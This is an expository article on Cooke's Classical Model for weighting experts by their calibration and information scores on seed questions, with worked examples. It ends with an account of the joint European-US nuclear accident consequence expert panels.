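# Weighting experts by their performance on questions with known answers

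## Why experts are tested on questions with known answers

The Classical Model combines several experts' estimates into one, giving the most weight to the experts who did best on a test. The test consists of seed questions, also called calibration questions, from the experts' own field. The analyst running the study knows the true answers, or will know them before the study ends, but the experts do not. The resulting weights are applied to the experts' answers to the target questions, which are the ones the study exists to answer and for which nobody has a measurement.

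Roger Cooke developed the method at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands. He first proposed it in 1988 with two colleagues, Mendel and Thijs, and then wrote a book about it, *Experts in uncertainty* (Cooke, 1991). The word "classical" refers to classical hypothesis testing in statistics, which inspired the scoring. Cooke and Goossens (2008), in *TU Delft expert judgment data base*, counted 45 expert panels that had used seed questions. These panels made more than 67,000 individual judgments, on subjects from reactor accidents to falls from ladders.

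### A number nobody has measured

The method grew out of nuclear safety. After a reactor accident, officials have to decide on evacuation, decontamination and food bans. They rely on models of how radioactive material spreads through the air and the food chain and how many cancers result. These models contain scores of uncertain parameters, so the officials ask experts to estimate them, and the experts disagree. Goossens and Cooke point out in *Expert judgement* that such disagreement is to be expected, since nobody would speak of large uncertainty if the experts all gave the same answer.

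An official who follows a single expert can be accused of favouring the interests that the expert's view suits. Looking for a disinterested expert does not solve this. Goossens and Cooke observe that experts have jobs and reputations to protect, and that they would disagree even without those interests.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's reactor safety study of 1975, known as the Rasmussen report, included all the raw expert data, which revealed very large differences between experts. Cooke (2021), in *Building on Foundations*, an interview about the method's history, praises that openness but finds how the report's distributions were then chosen "rather inscrutable". In a second generation of studies, analysts recorded the experts' reasoning and gave every expert the same weight. Cooke places his own work in a third generation, in which analysts also measured the experts' performance.

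### What an expert states

In most studies the expert gives three quantiles for each unknown quantity. A quantile is a value that the truth will fall below with a stated probability, usually 5%, 50% or 95%.

Suppose a friend asks a regular driver how long Friday's trip to the airport will take, and the driver answers 35, 45 and 80 minutes. She means that the trip has a 5% chance of taking less than 35 minutes, an even chance of taking more than 45, and a 5% chance of taking more than 80. Her range extends further above 45 than below it because traffic can add more time than an empty road can save. A second driver might answer 43, 45 and 47. Both drivers' best guess is 45 minutes, but the friend would need to allow much more time if the first driver is right about the range.

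It takes a run of trips to show which driver has the better sense of her own uncertainty. If a driver has given such ranges for 20 trips, about two trips should fall outside them. Cooke and Goossens use the same arithmetic in *Procedures Guide for Structured Expert Judgment* (1999), a manual they wrote for the European Commission. Three or four misses in 20 could easily be bad luck, but ten would suggest that the expert draws the ranges too narrowly.

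Older methods asked experts for a single best guess. According to the 1999 guide, a best guess gives no idea of how far it might be from the truth, which is what a decision-maker facing large uncertainty most needs to know. Best guesses are also hard to score across a whole questionnaire, because there is no natural way to add an error in kilograms to an error in percentage points. If experts give quantiles instead, the analyst only has to count how often the true value falls in each interval, whatever the units.

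Much of the work is in wording the questions. The guide tells analysts to ask only about things that someone could in principle observe, in terms the experts already use. For instance, modellers of airborne releases often write the width of a plume as *ax^b*, where *x* is the distance downwind. Experts have seen measured plume widths, but they have no intuition for *a* and *b*. So the analyst asks for the width at several distances and calculates *a* and *b* from the answers.

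Questions about probabilities need similar care. "What is your uncertainty about the probability that this pump fails?" is poorly posed, because no one can observe a probability. The guide's alternative is to ask how many of a million pumps of a given type will fail within 1,000 hours of continuous service. Each question fixes some conditions and leaves others open. If the stated condition is that cloud covers five-eighths of the sky, an expert may want to know whether the clouds are high or low. The analyst replies that this is unknown and that the expert's range should allow for both.

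### From many answers to one

A model usually needs one distribution for each parameter, so the analyst has to combine the panel's answers. Some methods rely on the experts influencing each other. The best known is Delphi, which Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, describe as a controlled exchange of information between anonymous panellists over several rounds, with the average of the final round taken as the group's judgment. Between rounds, the panellists see one another's estimates and reasons and may revise their own. Others, such as facilitated workshops, have the experts discuss the question directly. Some organisers aim for agreement on a single distribution, while others use the discussion to give everyone the same information and then average the answers each expert gives afterwards.

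Goossens and Cooke are sceptical of methods built on interaction between experts, largely because a 1999 review by Clemen and Winkler found that these seem to do worse than simple mathematical rules. The review also found that a group tends to beat its average member, but that its best member often beats the group. Another worry is that agreement can conceal uncertainty. In Resources' *The Cooke Method*, Willy Aspinall, a risk consultant who has used Cooke's method on volcanoes, says that trying to force a consensus in complex situations can be counterproductive. He thinks it is better to quantify the uncertainty and take it into account in the decision.

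The simplest mathematical rule is to weight experts equally, which means averaging their distributions. The 1999 guide calls this the method to prefer when nothing better is available, and the Clemen and Winkler review supports it as much as any more elaborate rule. But one expert with eccentric views can pull the average a long way, even without a track record that justifies that influence. As the panel grows, the average can also become too spread out to be very informative.

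Cooke's alternative is to weight experts by their performance. The analyst still averages the experts' distributions, but gives more weight to an expert whose intervals contained the true answers to the seed questions about as often as the stated probabilities implied and were narrow enough to be useful.

Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, describe a study of invasive species in the North American Great Lakes in which Rothlisberger and colleagues asked nine experts 13 seed questions and 41 target questions. The seed questions covered figures such as the weight of fish landed commercially in 2006, which US agencies had not yet published. The target questions included what the same figures would have been if the St Lawrence Seaway had never opened and ships had never brought in the invasive species, and no agency will ever publish those figures. Performance weighting gave seven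 of the nine experts zero weight. The performance-weighted and equal-weighted results had similar medians, but the equal-weighted 90% ranges were on average 34% wider.

Experts are tested mainly because nobody seems able to pick out the good ones in advance. Colson and Cooke reviewed 33 studies from 2006 to early 2015 and found that only 87 of 320 experts, all established in their fields, gave ranges that would pass a conventional statistical test at the 5% level. Asking experts to rate each other does not help much either. Burgman and colleagues, whose review of six panels Colson and Cooke cite, found that peer rankings tracked years of experience and publications but not performance on the questions.

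The 1999 guide attributes poor scores to unfamiliarity with expressing uncertainty as probabilities, a skill that scientific training does not usually teach. The test measures this skill, which a risk modeller needs the experts to have. Poor scores therefore do not show that most of these experts lacked knowledge of their subject.

Discussion and testing can also go together. The IDEA protocol combines Delphi-like feedback rounds with Cooke's method, and Cooke calls it "a very promising initiative".

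### What a panel is for

How to merge the answers depends partly on what the study is meant to achieve, and Cooke and Goossens distinguish three possible goals.

A census is meant to describe the spread of opinion in a field, so it can make sense to weight experts by how typical they are. Cooke and Goossens quote Nuclear Regulatory Commission guidance on earthquake hazard, under which the one outlier on a panel of five might properly get a weight of 1/100 instead of 1/5 if that better reflects the wider community. A census can accurately describe what a field believes even when the field is wrong.

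Political consensus aims to represent each group with a stake in the outcome, so the organisers seat equal numbers of experts from each group and weight them all equally. That may be the right way to get a result that everyone will accept. According to the 1999 guide, however, when experts' views follow those of their employers, the number of seats a view gets may depend on how much funding goes to the institutes whose experts hold it.

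The Classical Model is meant to achieve rational consensus, in which the parties agree on a method for producing the group's distribution before they know the result. They do not have to believe the result personally, but anyone who withdraws afterwards has to show that the method broke a condition that a scientific method should meet. A party may still withdraw because the result hurts its interests, but Cooke and Goossens do not count that as rational dissent.

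The phrase came from a 1981 book by Keith Lehrer and Carl Wagner, which describes a procedure where participants weight each other's opinions until the weights stop changing. Cooke thought the procedure was neither scientific nor practical, since busy experts will not travel long distances to grade one another. He kept the phrase but looked for a meaning closer to scientific practice.

### The four conditions

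Nobody could reasonably commit in advance to just any method, so Cooke and Goossens set four conditions that a method must meet.

Scrutability, or accountability, means that reviewers can inspect all the data and tools and reproduce the results. In practice, the organisers compromise by publishing the list of experts separately from the numbered sets of answers and letting only competent peer reviewers see who gave which answers. They do this because some experts, such as a toxicologist employed by a drug company, may not answer candidly if their answers will be printed beside their names.

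Empirical control means checking the experts' numbers against observations, which the seed questions make possible. Cooke considers empirical control the most consequential of the four and links it to Karl Popper's requirement that scientific claims be open to refutation.

Neutrality means that the method must encourage experts to say what they think. A simple scoring rule can fail to do this. For example, a rule might score an expert by the probability she gave to the outcome that occurred. If she believes that three outcomes have chances of 50%, 30% and 20% and reports those numbers, her expected score is 0.38. If she instead claims to be certain of the first outcome, her expected score rises to 0.50, so the rule rewards exaggeration. Cooke designed his scoring so that, over a long run of questions, honest answers receive the highest expected weight.

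Fairness means that nobody judges the experts before processing their answers, so a famous professor and a junior researcher are treated alike until then. But this applies only once the panel has been chosen, and the guide's criteria for choosing it include reputation, publications and awards.

These four conditions do not fully settle the argument for performance weights. An analyst can score an equal-weighted average on the seed questions as easily as a performance-weighted one, and an equal-weighted average that scored well could fairly be said to meet all four. Goossens and Cooke say only that the conditions are necessary. Cooke compares combining experts to an engineering problem, in which one sets objectives and looks for the design that performs best.

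### Why there should be something to test on

Experts can be needed even when relevant measurements exist. Cooke and Goossens say expert judgment is suited to questions where theory and measurements bear on a quantity, but the quantity itself can't be measured because doing so would be too expensive or unethical, or would involve impractical distances or spans of time. The speed of light is not a suitable subject, because physicists have measured it and every expert would give the same figure. The inclinations of a god are also unsuitable, because no one has scientific expertise on the matter.

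If people have real expertise, the argument goes, they acquired it from measurements of some kind, and an analyst can draw seed questions from measurements of that kind. The standard example is how poisonous a substance is to humans. Researchers can't ethically measure that, but they have measured toxicity in other species. Similarly, measuring how far a toxic plume has spread is practically impossible 50 km from its source but quite possible at 1 km.

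This seems right as an argument that related measurements exist, though it is nearly true by definition. But those measurements may not make usable seed questions. Fields that need expert panels are often small, and their members tend to know the published results already, so the analyst may have to find unpublished data or wait for a forthcoming report. General-knowledge questions are no substitute. In an experiment described in the 1999 guide, teachers at a technical training institution did significantly better than their students on technical questions, but no better on general knowledge.

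A harder issue is whether the seed questions are relevant, since someone who judges plume widths well at 1 km may not judge them well at 50 km. In 1999 Cooke and Goossens conceded that they had no direct proof that performance on questions from a neighbouring field carries over to the questions of interest, and researchers have since argued at length over whether performance weights beat equal weights on new questions. In any particular study, Cooke and Goossens leave the decision to whoever commissioned it. If that person would want to give equal influence to an expert who was overconfident and far off on the seed questions and one who was accurate and precise, then the seed questions were the wrong ones.

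Cooke and Goossens say that rational consensus is not a feasible goal if no suitable seed questions can be found, and that the analyst should then fall back on a census or a political consensus. Colson and Cooke cite the risk analyst Granger Morgan's warning that there may be no predictive expertise to test when an outcome depends heavily on how people behave.

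## How experts are scored, weighted and combined

Once the analyst has the panel's answers and the true values of the seed questions, the rest of the Classical Model is arithmetic. Each expert gets a calibration score and an information score, which the analyst multiplies to get a weight. Experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get zero weight, and the analyst takes a weighted average of the remaining experts' distributions. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) sets out the formulas using imaginary experts. Three of them, who each answer ten seed questions, make a convenient worked example.

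### The calibration score

An expert's three quantiles divide the possible values into four bins: below the 5% quantile, from there up to the median, from the median up to the 95% quantile, and above that. Whatever the question, the expert has said that the truth will land in these bins with probabilities

*p* = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05).

The analyst counts how many of the *N* true values fell in each bin and divides by *N* to get the observed proportions *s* = (*s*₁, *s*₂, *s*₃, *s*₄). In the example, Expert A has *s* = (0.1, 0.4, 0.4, 0.1), Expert B has (0.1, 0.6, 0.2, 0.1) and Expert C has (0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3). So two of the ten true values fell outside A's 90% ranges, two outside B's and six outside C's.

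The gap between what the expert stated and what happened is the relative information of *s* with respect to *p*, also known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

*I*(*s*; *p*) = *s*₁ ln(*s*₁/*p*₁) + *s*₂ ln(*s*₂/*p*₂) + *s*₃ ln(*s*₃/*p*₃) + *s*₄ ln(*s*₄/*p*₄)

An empty bin contributes nothing, and the total is zero only if *s* and *p* match exactly. The analyst then multiplies by 2*N*, because the same gap is stronger evidence when it comes from more questions. If the expert's probabilities are right and the seeds are independent, 2*N*·*I*(*s*; *p*) approximately follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom when *N* is large. The four proportions must add up to one, so only three of them can vary freely.

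The calibration score is the p-value of this test. It is the chance that an expert whose probabilities were exactly right would do at least this badly by luck.

For A, each outer bin contributes 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.05) = 0.0693 and each inner bin contributes 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.45) = −0.0471. The sum is 0.0444, which multiplied by 20 gives 0.888, and the chance of a chi-square value at least that large is 0.83. For B the sum is 0.1491, the statistic is 2.98 and the score is 0.39. For C they are 0.7507, 15.01 and 0.0018. (Hanea and Nane describe C's score as being of the order of 0.01, but their formula gives the lower figure.)

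With only ten seeds, nobody can score 1, because a perfect match would need half a true value in each outer bin and four and a half in each inner one. A's result is as close as anyone can get. Twenty seeds is the smallest number that allows a perfect score. Excessive caution also lowers the score. An expert whose ranges caught all ten true values, five on each side of the medians, would score 0.55, because someone giving accurate 90% ranges should miss occasionally.

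Hanea and Nane gave B the same answers as A, except that on four questions B's median was exactly the true value. The scoring rule counts a true value that equals the median in the bin below it, so these four exactly correct medians reduce B's score by more than half.

The score also depends on the number of seeds. B's proportions would score only 0.11 if they came from 20 seeds instead of ten. To compare experts from two studies fairly, the analyst calculates each expert's proportions from all the seeds but uses the smaller study's *N* in the factor 2*N*. Excalibur, the standard software for the method, has a setting for this, the calibration power, which is the ratio of the reduced *N* to the full *N*.

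Analysts have sometimes lowered the power to shrink the differences between experts. If everyone on a panel scores below 0.0001, the best of them may get all the weight, and a lower power gives some of the others weight too. Cooke and Goossens report that the analysts in an early study of space debris chose the power that gave the best-performing pooled distribution, a procedure since abandoned. Hanea and Nane would adjust the power only to compare studies. They think equal weights are a much better choice when a whole panel scores that low.

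The test treats the seeds as independent, but they may not be. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) points out that one anomaly shared by several seeds can give a well-calibrated expert a very low score.

### The information score

An expert could score well on calibration with ranges too wide to be useful. The second score therefore measures how concentrated each expert's distributions are, compared with a flat background distribution over the same range of values.

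To set the ends of that range for each question, the analyst first finds the lowest and highest values among all the experts' quantiles and, if the question is a seed, the true value. The analyst then extends the interval between them at both ends, usually by 10% of its length. This extended interval is the intrinsic range, from *L*\* to *U*\*.

Suppose the question asks for a percentage. A answers 30, 50 and 70, B answers 40, 50 and 60, and C answers 5, 15 and 25. The lowest value is 5 and the highest is 70, so the rule adds 6.5 at each end and gives a range from −1.5 to 76.5. A percentage cannot be negative, so the analyst can use 0 to 100 instead.

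Next, the analyst turns each expert's three numbers into a full distribution by spreading the probability evenly within each bin. A's distribution has 5% between 0 and 30, 45% between 30 and 50, 45% between 50 and 70, and 5% between 70 and 100. With a flat background, this distribution adds the least information to what the expert said.

If *r*₁ to *r*₄ are the shares of the intrinsic range that the four bins take up, the information score for the question is

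0.05 ln(0.05/*r*₁) + 0.45 ln(0.45/*r*₂) + 0.45 ln(0.45/*r*₃) + 0.05 ln(0.05/*r*₄).

A's bins cover 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3 of the range. The outer bins contribute −0.0896 each and the inner bins 0.3649 each, for a total of 0.55. The same calculation gives just under 1.15 for B and just under 1.22 for C, which Hanea and Nane print as 1.14 and 1.21. An expert's overall information score is the average of their scores on all the seed questions.

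The score depends on how the probability is distributed within the 90% range as well as on the range's width. An expert who answers 15, 17 and 75 has a 90% range three times as wide as B's but gets almost the same score, because 45% of the probability lies between 15 and 17.

An expert's information score also depends on the rest of the panel. One expert with an extreme answer widens the intrinsic range and raises everyone else's score, so information scores from different studies are not comparable. Extending the range by more than 10% tends to hide the differences between experts. If the answers to a question span more than about four orders of magnitude, analysts usually take logarithms first and use a background that is flat on that scale. Hanea and Nane say that this rule comes from experience and has no theory behind it.

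### From scores to weights

An expert's combined score is the calibration score times the information score, or zero if the calibration score is below the cut-off. Dividing each combined score by the panel's total gives weights that add up to one. The calculation below uses no cut-off and assumes that the three information scores above are also the experts' averages over the ten seeds.

| | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C |
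|---|---|---|---|
| Observed proportions | 0.1, 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 |
| 2*N*·*I*(*s*; *p*) | 0.888 | 2.981 | 15.014 |
| Calibration score | 0.828 | 0.395 | 0.0018 |
| Information score | 0.55 | 1.14 | 1.21 |
| Combined score | 0.456 | 0.450 | 0.0022 |
| Weight | 0.502 | 0.496 | 0.002 |

B has about half of A's calibration score but twice the information score, so their weights are almost equal. C is the most informative of the three but gets almost no weight. To match A's weight, C would need an information score of about 250.

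No expert could get near that, because the information score grows only with the logarithm of how narrow an expert's ranges are. B's range of 40 to 60 is half as wide as A's range of 30 to 70, which adds about 0.6 to B's score. Halving the range again would add about the same. Among the 322 experts in the Delft studies from before 2006, information scores ran from 0.25 to 3.81, a factor of about 15.

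Calibration scores vary far more. An expert with ten seeds scores 0.83 with two misses, 0.10 with four and 0.0018 with six, if the misses are split evenly between high and low and the other true values are also evenly split. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, found that the best and worst scores on a panel generally differed by a factor of 10,000 or more.

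Calibration therefore almost entirely determines the product of the two scores, and information matters only between experts whose calibration is similar. Cooke designed the scoring this way so that an expert could not make up for being wrong by being precise.

These are global weights, which stay the same for every question. The analyst can instead use item weights, which combine an expert's calibration score with their information score for the question at hand. Item weights can be used even for target questions, because the information score can be calculated without the true answer. If A gave a narrow range on a target question and had an information score of 1.14, while B gave a wide range and had a score of 0.55, A's weight on that question would rise to about 0.81 and B's would fall to 0.19.

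Item weights let experts reduce their influence on questions where they know less, provided they can tell which questions those are. Cooke and Goossens have only anecdotal evidence that training improves this ability, and they normally use global weights unless item weights do markedly better. In Hanea and Nane's comparison, item weights gave the higher combined score in 41% of studies.

### Choosing the cut-off

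According to Cooke and Goossens, rewarding honest answers in the long run requires a cut-off but does not determine its value. In *Response to discussants*, Cooke (2008) admits that in the early days "we did not really know what to do with the significance level".

A pooled distribution has quantiles for every seed question, so the analyst can score it as if it were another expert. To choose the cut-off, the analyst tries each possible value and keeps the one whose pooled distribution has the highest combined score.

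Only a few cut-offs need to be tried, because the result changes only when an expert drops out. The example has three: 0.0018 keeps everyone, 0.395 removes C and leaves A and B with about half the weight each, and 0.828 leaves only A. The bin counts don't show which is best, because the quantiles of the pooled distribution depend on the experts' actual answers.

Cooke and Goossens tried a simpler method on real data, searching for whatever set of weights gave the best pooled score. They found that these weights often bore little relation to how well each expert had done. They did not want to encourage experts to slant their answers to get a particular result, or to make an expert's influence look haphazard.

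A study of Dutch office rents shows how the restriction can lower the combined score. Three portfolio managers had calibration scores of 0.33, 0.15 and 0.02. Combining the first and third would have scored higher than using the first alone, but any cut-off low enough to include the third manager also includes the second. The first manager therefore received all the weight. The result was also sensitive to the choice of seeds. When the analysts removed the 16 seeds one at a time, the pooled distribution changed substantially in eight cases, because the second manager's score had dropped below the third's.

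Pooling greatly improves calibration on the seed questions. Hanea and Nane report that 73% of the 322 experts had calibration scores below 0.05, compared with only 6.7% of the 222 pooled distributions they examined. Some of those distributions weighted experts equally, so performance weights cannot explain all of the improvement. The optimised distributions also had an advantage because they were scored on the questions used to choose their weights. However, Cooke and colleagues found that performance weights still beat equal weights on held-back seed questions in 42 of 49 studies.

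### Averaging distributions and averaging quantiles

The final step is a linear pool. If *F*ᵢ(*x*) is the probability that expert *i* gives to the truth being at or below *x*, the pooled probability is

*F*(*x*) = *w*₁*F*₁(*x*) + *w*₂*F*₂(*x*) + … ,

where the weights *w*ᵢ add up to one. The analyst calculates this for every value of *x* and then reads off the pooled 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles.

Averaging the experts' quantiles directly gives a different answer. The table below uses the three answers to the percentage question.

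| Method | 5% | 50% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributions averaged with performance weights (no cut-off) | 30.3 | 50.0 | 69.5 |
| Distributions averaged with equal weights | 6.8 | 43.2 | 68.3 |
| Quantiles averaged with equal weights | 25.0 | 38.3 | 51.7 |

C disagrees strongly with the other two. With equal weights, averaging the distributions produces a 90% range about 61 points wide, which covers both C's estimate and those of the other two. Averaging the quantiles produces a range less than 27 points wide, which is the average width of the three experts' own ranges and would be the same however far apart their estimates were. It also gives a median of 38.3, which only A considers at all likely.

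Cooke and colleagues give a starker example. If one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, averaging the quantiles gives a range of 5 to 6, where both experts think the value is very unlikely to be. Averaging quantiles and averaging distributions can even give different medians. For two lognormal distributions with the same relative spread and medians of 1 and 9, averaging the quantiles gives a median of 5, but averaging the distributions gives a median of 3.

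Averaging quantiles is also called harmonic weighting, because at each quantile the resulting density is the harmonic mean of the experts' densities. Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, tested it on 33 studies. A test at the conventional 5% level would reject its calibration in 18 of them, and a test at the 0.1% level would reject it in nine. It was slightly more informative than performance weighting but much worse calibrated, and it had the best combined score in only four studies.

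### What the scoring promises about honesty

Cooke describes the weights as an "asymptotically strictly proper" scoring rule for average probabilities. A scoring rule is strictly proper if experts can maximise their expected score only by stating what they believe. "Asymptotically" means this holds once there are enough questions.

Suppose an expert believes that the true values will fall independently into her four bins with probabilities *q*. If she states *q* and there are many seeds, she should expect the test statistic to follow the chi-square distribution and her p-value to be equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. With a cut-off of *α*, her expected calibration score approaches (1 − *α*²)/2, which is about one half when the cut-off is low.

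If she states probabilities other than *q*, she should expect the observed proportions to settle near *q*, a fixed distance from what she stated. The statistic then grows with the number of seeds, and her expected score shrinks towards zero. For any particular false statement, honesty gives her a higher expected score once there are enough seeds. Cooke proves this and shows that it still holds when the score is multiplied by the information score, as long as the information score stays between two fixed positive limits.

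The guarantee does not specify how many seeds are enough. The closer a false statement is to the expert's real belief, the more seeds it takes to ensure that the expert gains nothing by making it. Ten may be far too few. Critics have objected that the calibration score is not a proper scoring rule, and Cooke's proof does not contradict them, because it covers only the long run.

The guarantee also does not apply to single questions. Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asks whether the weights give experts a reason to report their beliefs honestly for each variable, and the proof does not show that they do. In the version of the result that Cooke and Goossens describe, the expert has already given her values and can change only the probabilities attached to them.

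An expert who is free to choose the values could cheat. On 20 seeds, she could give one range that is obviously too low, one that is obviously too high, and 18 that are certain to contain the truth, with the median far too low on nine of the 18 and far too high on the other nine. Her calibration score would be a perfect 1, even though none of her answers reflected her beliefs. To cheat on the seeds and still give her real views on the target questions, she would have to recognise the seeds, which is easier when they concern past events than when they are predictions mixed in with the targets.

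Some scoring rules reward honesty on each question, but Cooke and Goossens found them unsuitable for weighting experts. They wanted a familiar measure that scores a whole set of answers together and gives calibration the most influence.

The proof also assumes that the expert treats the seed questions as independent. Real experts might not, since someone who saw several of her ranges miss the true answer would probably widen the rest. Cooke and Goossens reply that the assumption describes what the decision-maker wants from an expert, not how experts think. The study needs people who do not have to learn from the exercise that their ranges are too narrow.

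Honest answers do not guarantee a good pooled distribution. Cooke and Goossens say that no theorem shows performance weights to be better than equal weights or the best expert alone, and they treat the question as a matter of experience.

### Objections to the arithmetic

Using a p-value as a weight is odd, because p-values do not measure how good an expert is. Two perfectly calibrated experts would still get more or less random p-values between 0 and 1. One could get 0.9 and the other 0.1, and if their information scores were equal, the first would get nine times the weight by luck alone.

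Cooke and Goossens answer that they use the language of hypothesis testing without rejecting anybody, and that the score measures how well the data support an expert's probabilities. Hanea and Nane concede that A and B are both well calibrated, and that the gap between their scores of 0.83 and 0.39 should not be taken to mean that A is much better. Yet the formula gives A about twice the credit for calibration. This probably does little harm when the good experts give similar answers, since moving weight between them then barely changes the combined answer, but it matters more when they disagree. The much larger gap between A and C is better evidence of a real difference, because luck is a poor explanation for C's six misses in ten.

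The p-values are also inexact. Hanea and Nane simulated the test and found that with ten seeds the statistic's distribution is quite far from chi-square. Every possible set of ten outcomes is at least as far from *p* as A's, so A's exact p-value is 1, but the chi-square approximation gives 0.83. The approximation changes the weights, but experts who answered the same number of seeds stay in the same order because a smaller gap always earns a higher score. It works well with 100 seeds, but Hanea and Nane consider that many infeasible in practice.

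Another complaint is that the method ignores how far an expert's best guess was from the truth. A true value just above the expert's range counts the same as one a hundred times higher. Analysts usually can't score distance because the questions use different units. In the office rent study the units were all the same, so Cooke and Goossens could have scored it, but they warn that such a rule might not be proper. The equal-weighted medians in that study were slightly closer to the true rents than the performance-weighted ones, even though equal weighting had a much lower calibration score (0.06 against 0.33).

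That case seems to be unusual. Cooke and colleagues compared errors across 49 studies, using ratios so that the units cancelled. Averaging the experts' medians with equal weights gave errors about 1.6 times as large as taking the medians of the performance-weighted distributions. Some of that improvement came from averaging distributions instead of medians. When both methods averaged distributions, equal weights gave errors only about 1.2 times as large. These comparisons used the same seed questions that set the weights, although the weights are not designed to minimize errors.

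Clients most readily object that the method can end up relying on one person. In 15 of the 45 panels that Cooke and Goossens reviewed, a single expert received all the weight. Their standard reply is that "zero weight does not mean zero value", because the other experts' knowledge is already represented and the rest of the panel shows how well the answer would hold up without the top expert.

Experts with zero weight also affect the result directly, because their answers help set the intrinsic range. Hanea and Nane describe a panel on ice sheets in which only two experts received any weight. When the analysts removed a third expert, whose weight was zero, the calibration score of the pooled distribution fell from 0.7 to 0.3.

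This reply deals better with the worry that the other experts wasted their time than with the worry that the study has lost their views. The cut-off does not check whether an expert's knowledge duplicates someone else's. C's answer to the percentage question was nothing like A's or B's, so it was not redundant. It is left out because C did badly on the seed questions, which may be a good reason.

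The cut-off can also miss the best group. In a defence study that Hanea and Nane cite, three experts tied for the highest calibration score possible with 13 seed questions. A cut-off cannot separate experts with the same score, so the optimised distribution included all three, and it performed worse than they did individually. Removing one of them brought the score back up.

Larger panels seem to make the outcome less dependent on any one expert. In a bachelor's thesis at Delft, *Robustness and Discrepancy Analysis in Expert Judgment Studies*, De Nooy (2025) removed experts and seed questions from 49 studies and recalculated the pooled distributions. The distributions' calibration scores became more stable as the number of experts grew. Adding seed questions helped with some weighting methods but not others.

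A client who still dislikes the weights does not have to use them. Cooke and Goossens see no scientific objection to equal weights as long as the equal-weighted distribution is acceptably calibrated on the seed questions.

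## Nuclear accidents: the joint European and US expert panels

The Rasmussen report of 1975 brought uncertainty analysis into public decisions about reactor risk, according to Gregory and Harper of Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico. Its raw data showed how widely its experts disagreed. Officials had less information before then. In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that a severe reactor accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of property damage. The US Atomic Energy Commission polled experts and put the chance of such an accident at around one in a million per reactor per year. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the Commission admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure.

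Publishing the experts' disagreement did not settle how wide the final ranges should be. The Lewis Committee, a review body, called the Rasmussen report's error bounds "greatly understated". An industry study replied that the bounds were perhaps understated, but not necessarily by a great deal, according to *WASH-1400* (1981), an article named after the report's serial number. The report's opaque choice of distributions probably made the dispute harder to resolve.

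### What the accident models needed

In 1990 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published NUREG-1150, a risk study of five US power plants. Its analysts used an extensive expert review to describe how a reactor might fail and what it would release. They did not use such a review for what happens after the release, and the only uncertainty they included there was the weather. Later US and European studies also varied other inputs to this part of the calculation, but most of the ranges came from the people who had built the models.

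The NRC and the European Commission had each just completed a new model of accident consequences, MACCS in the United States and COSYMA in Europe. In 1991 they began a joint project to get ranges for the models' inputs from outside specialists. Harper's *Probabilistic accident consequence uncertainty analysis* describes the aim as producing "credible and traceable" distributions for those inputs. The sponsors gained a larger pool of experts by working together, and expected a joint result to be more acceptable politically.

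These models calculate how the plume spreads, how much of it reaches the ground, what doses people receive, how much gets into food, and how many people die, either within weeks or from cancer decades later. Each step simplifies reality. In a 1981 test in Idaho, researchers released a non-radioactive tracer gas and compared the measured concentrations with the predictions of three models. Gregory and Harper note that even the most sophisticated of the three could not reproduce the gas's behaviour.

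The project's organisers left the models' equations unchanged and asked only about measurable quantities, so the experts did not need to know the models or believe in them. The analysts then had to look for a distribution of model inputs that would reproduce the experts' distributions when run through the equations. This is called probabilistic inversion, and Cooke and Goossens describe such problems as mathematically hard.

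Cooke and Goossens report that the institutes that built and maintained the models of how radioactivity moves through soil, plants and animals could not supply a single expert able to state the uncertainty of the models' transfer coefficients.

### The experts and their training

*Expert judgement for a probabilistic accident consequence uncertainty analysis* (Goossens, Harper and colleagues, 2000) describes how the project chose 68 experts for eight panels. The organisers collected names from the literature and from other organisations, and committees in Europe and the United States then compared the candidates' CVs. They considered reputation and publications, and also looked for a balance of viewpoints. The project paid the experts for their time.

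The atmospheric dispersion panel included Frank Gifford, of the Pasquill–Gifford classes that modellers use to describe how stable the air is. The ten members of the external dose panel came from nine countries and included Mikhail Balonov from Russia and Ilya Likhtarev from Ukraine.

Together, the panels faced about 1,900 questions. For example, the deposition panel estimated how fast particles of five sizes settle on cities, meadows, forests and human skin at two wind speeds. Other experts estimated how much plutonium remains in the liver and skeleton up to 50 years after it enters the blood, what fraction of the caesium a cow eats ends up in its milk, and what radiation dose would kill half the people who received it.

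The experts first met for training, usually over two days. Cooke and Goossens describe training that included about two hours on subjective probability, talks on the models and the panel's subject, and a practice exercise that could use results from real experiments. The trainers also explained how the scoring worked. The experts then had six to ten weeks to prepare their answers and write up their reasoning, using any method they liked.

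Most panels met a second time to compare approaches without revealing any numbers. Each expert then gave final answers in a private session with two interviewers, one a specialist in subjective probability and the other in the panel's subject. Cooke and Goossens say these studies invested more in training than any others in the Delft database.

The panels drew on different kinds of evidence. Goossens and colleagues report that the external-dose experts relied mostly on observations from the Chernobyl accident and gave fairly narrow ranges. The deposition experts used many different models and gave wide ranges. Most of the cancer experts worked from the same records of Japanese atomic bomb survivors, so their medians were close for most organs, but they used different methods to set the ends of their ranges.

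### Scores on the seeds

Institutes in Britain, Germany and the Netherlands helped to develop the seed questions. For the panel on late health effects (mainly cancer), the seed questions were about results from a follow-up of the Hiroshima and Nagasaki survivors. The panel met in 1996 but the results were not due until 2001, so Cooke and Goossens could not score it in their 1999 guide. They give no scores for the external-dose panel either, so there is no check on whether that panel's narrow ranges were justified.

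The table below gives the calibration scores for the remaining panels. Dry and wet deposition appear separately, although one panel covered both.

| Subject | Seeds | Performance weights | Equal weights | Best single expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atmospheric dispersion | 23 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Dry deposition | 14 | 0.52 | 0.001 | 0.52 |
| Wet deposition | 19 | 0.25 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
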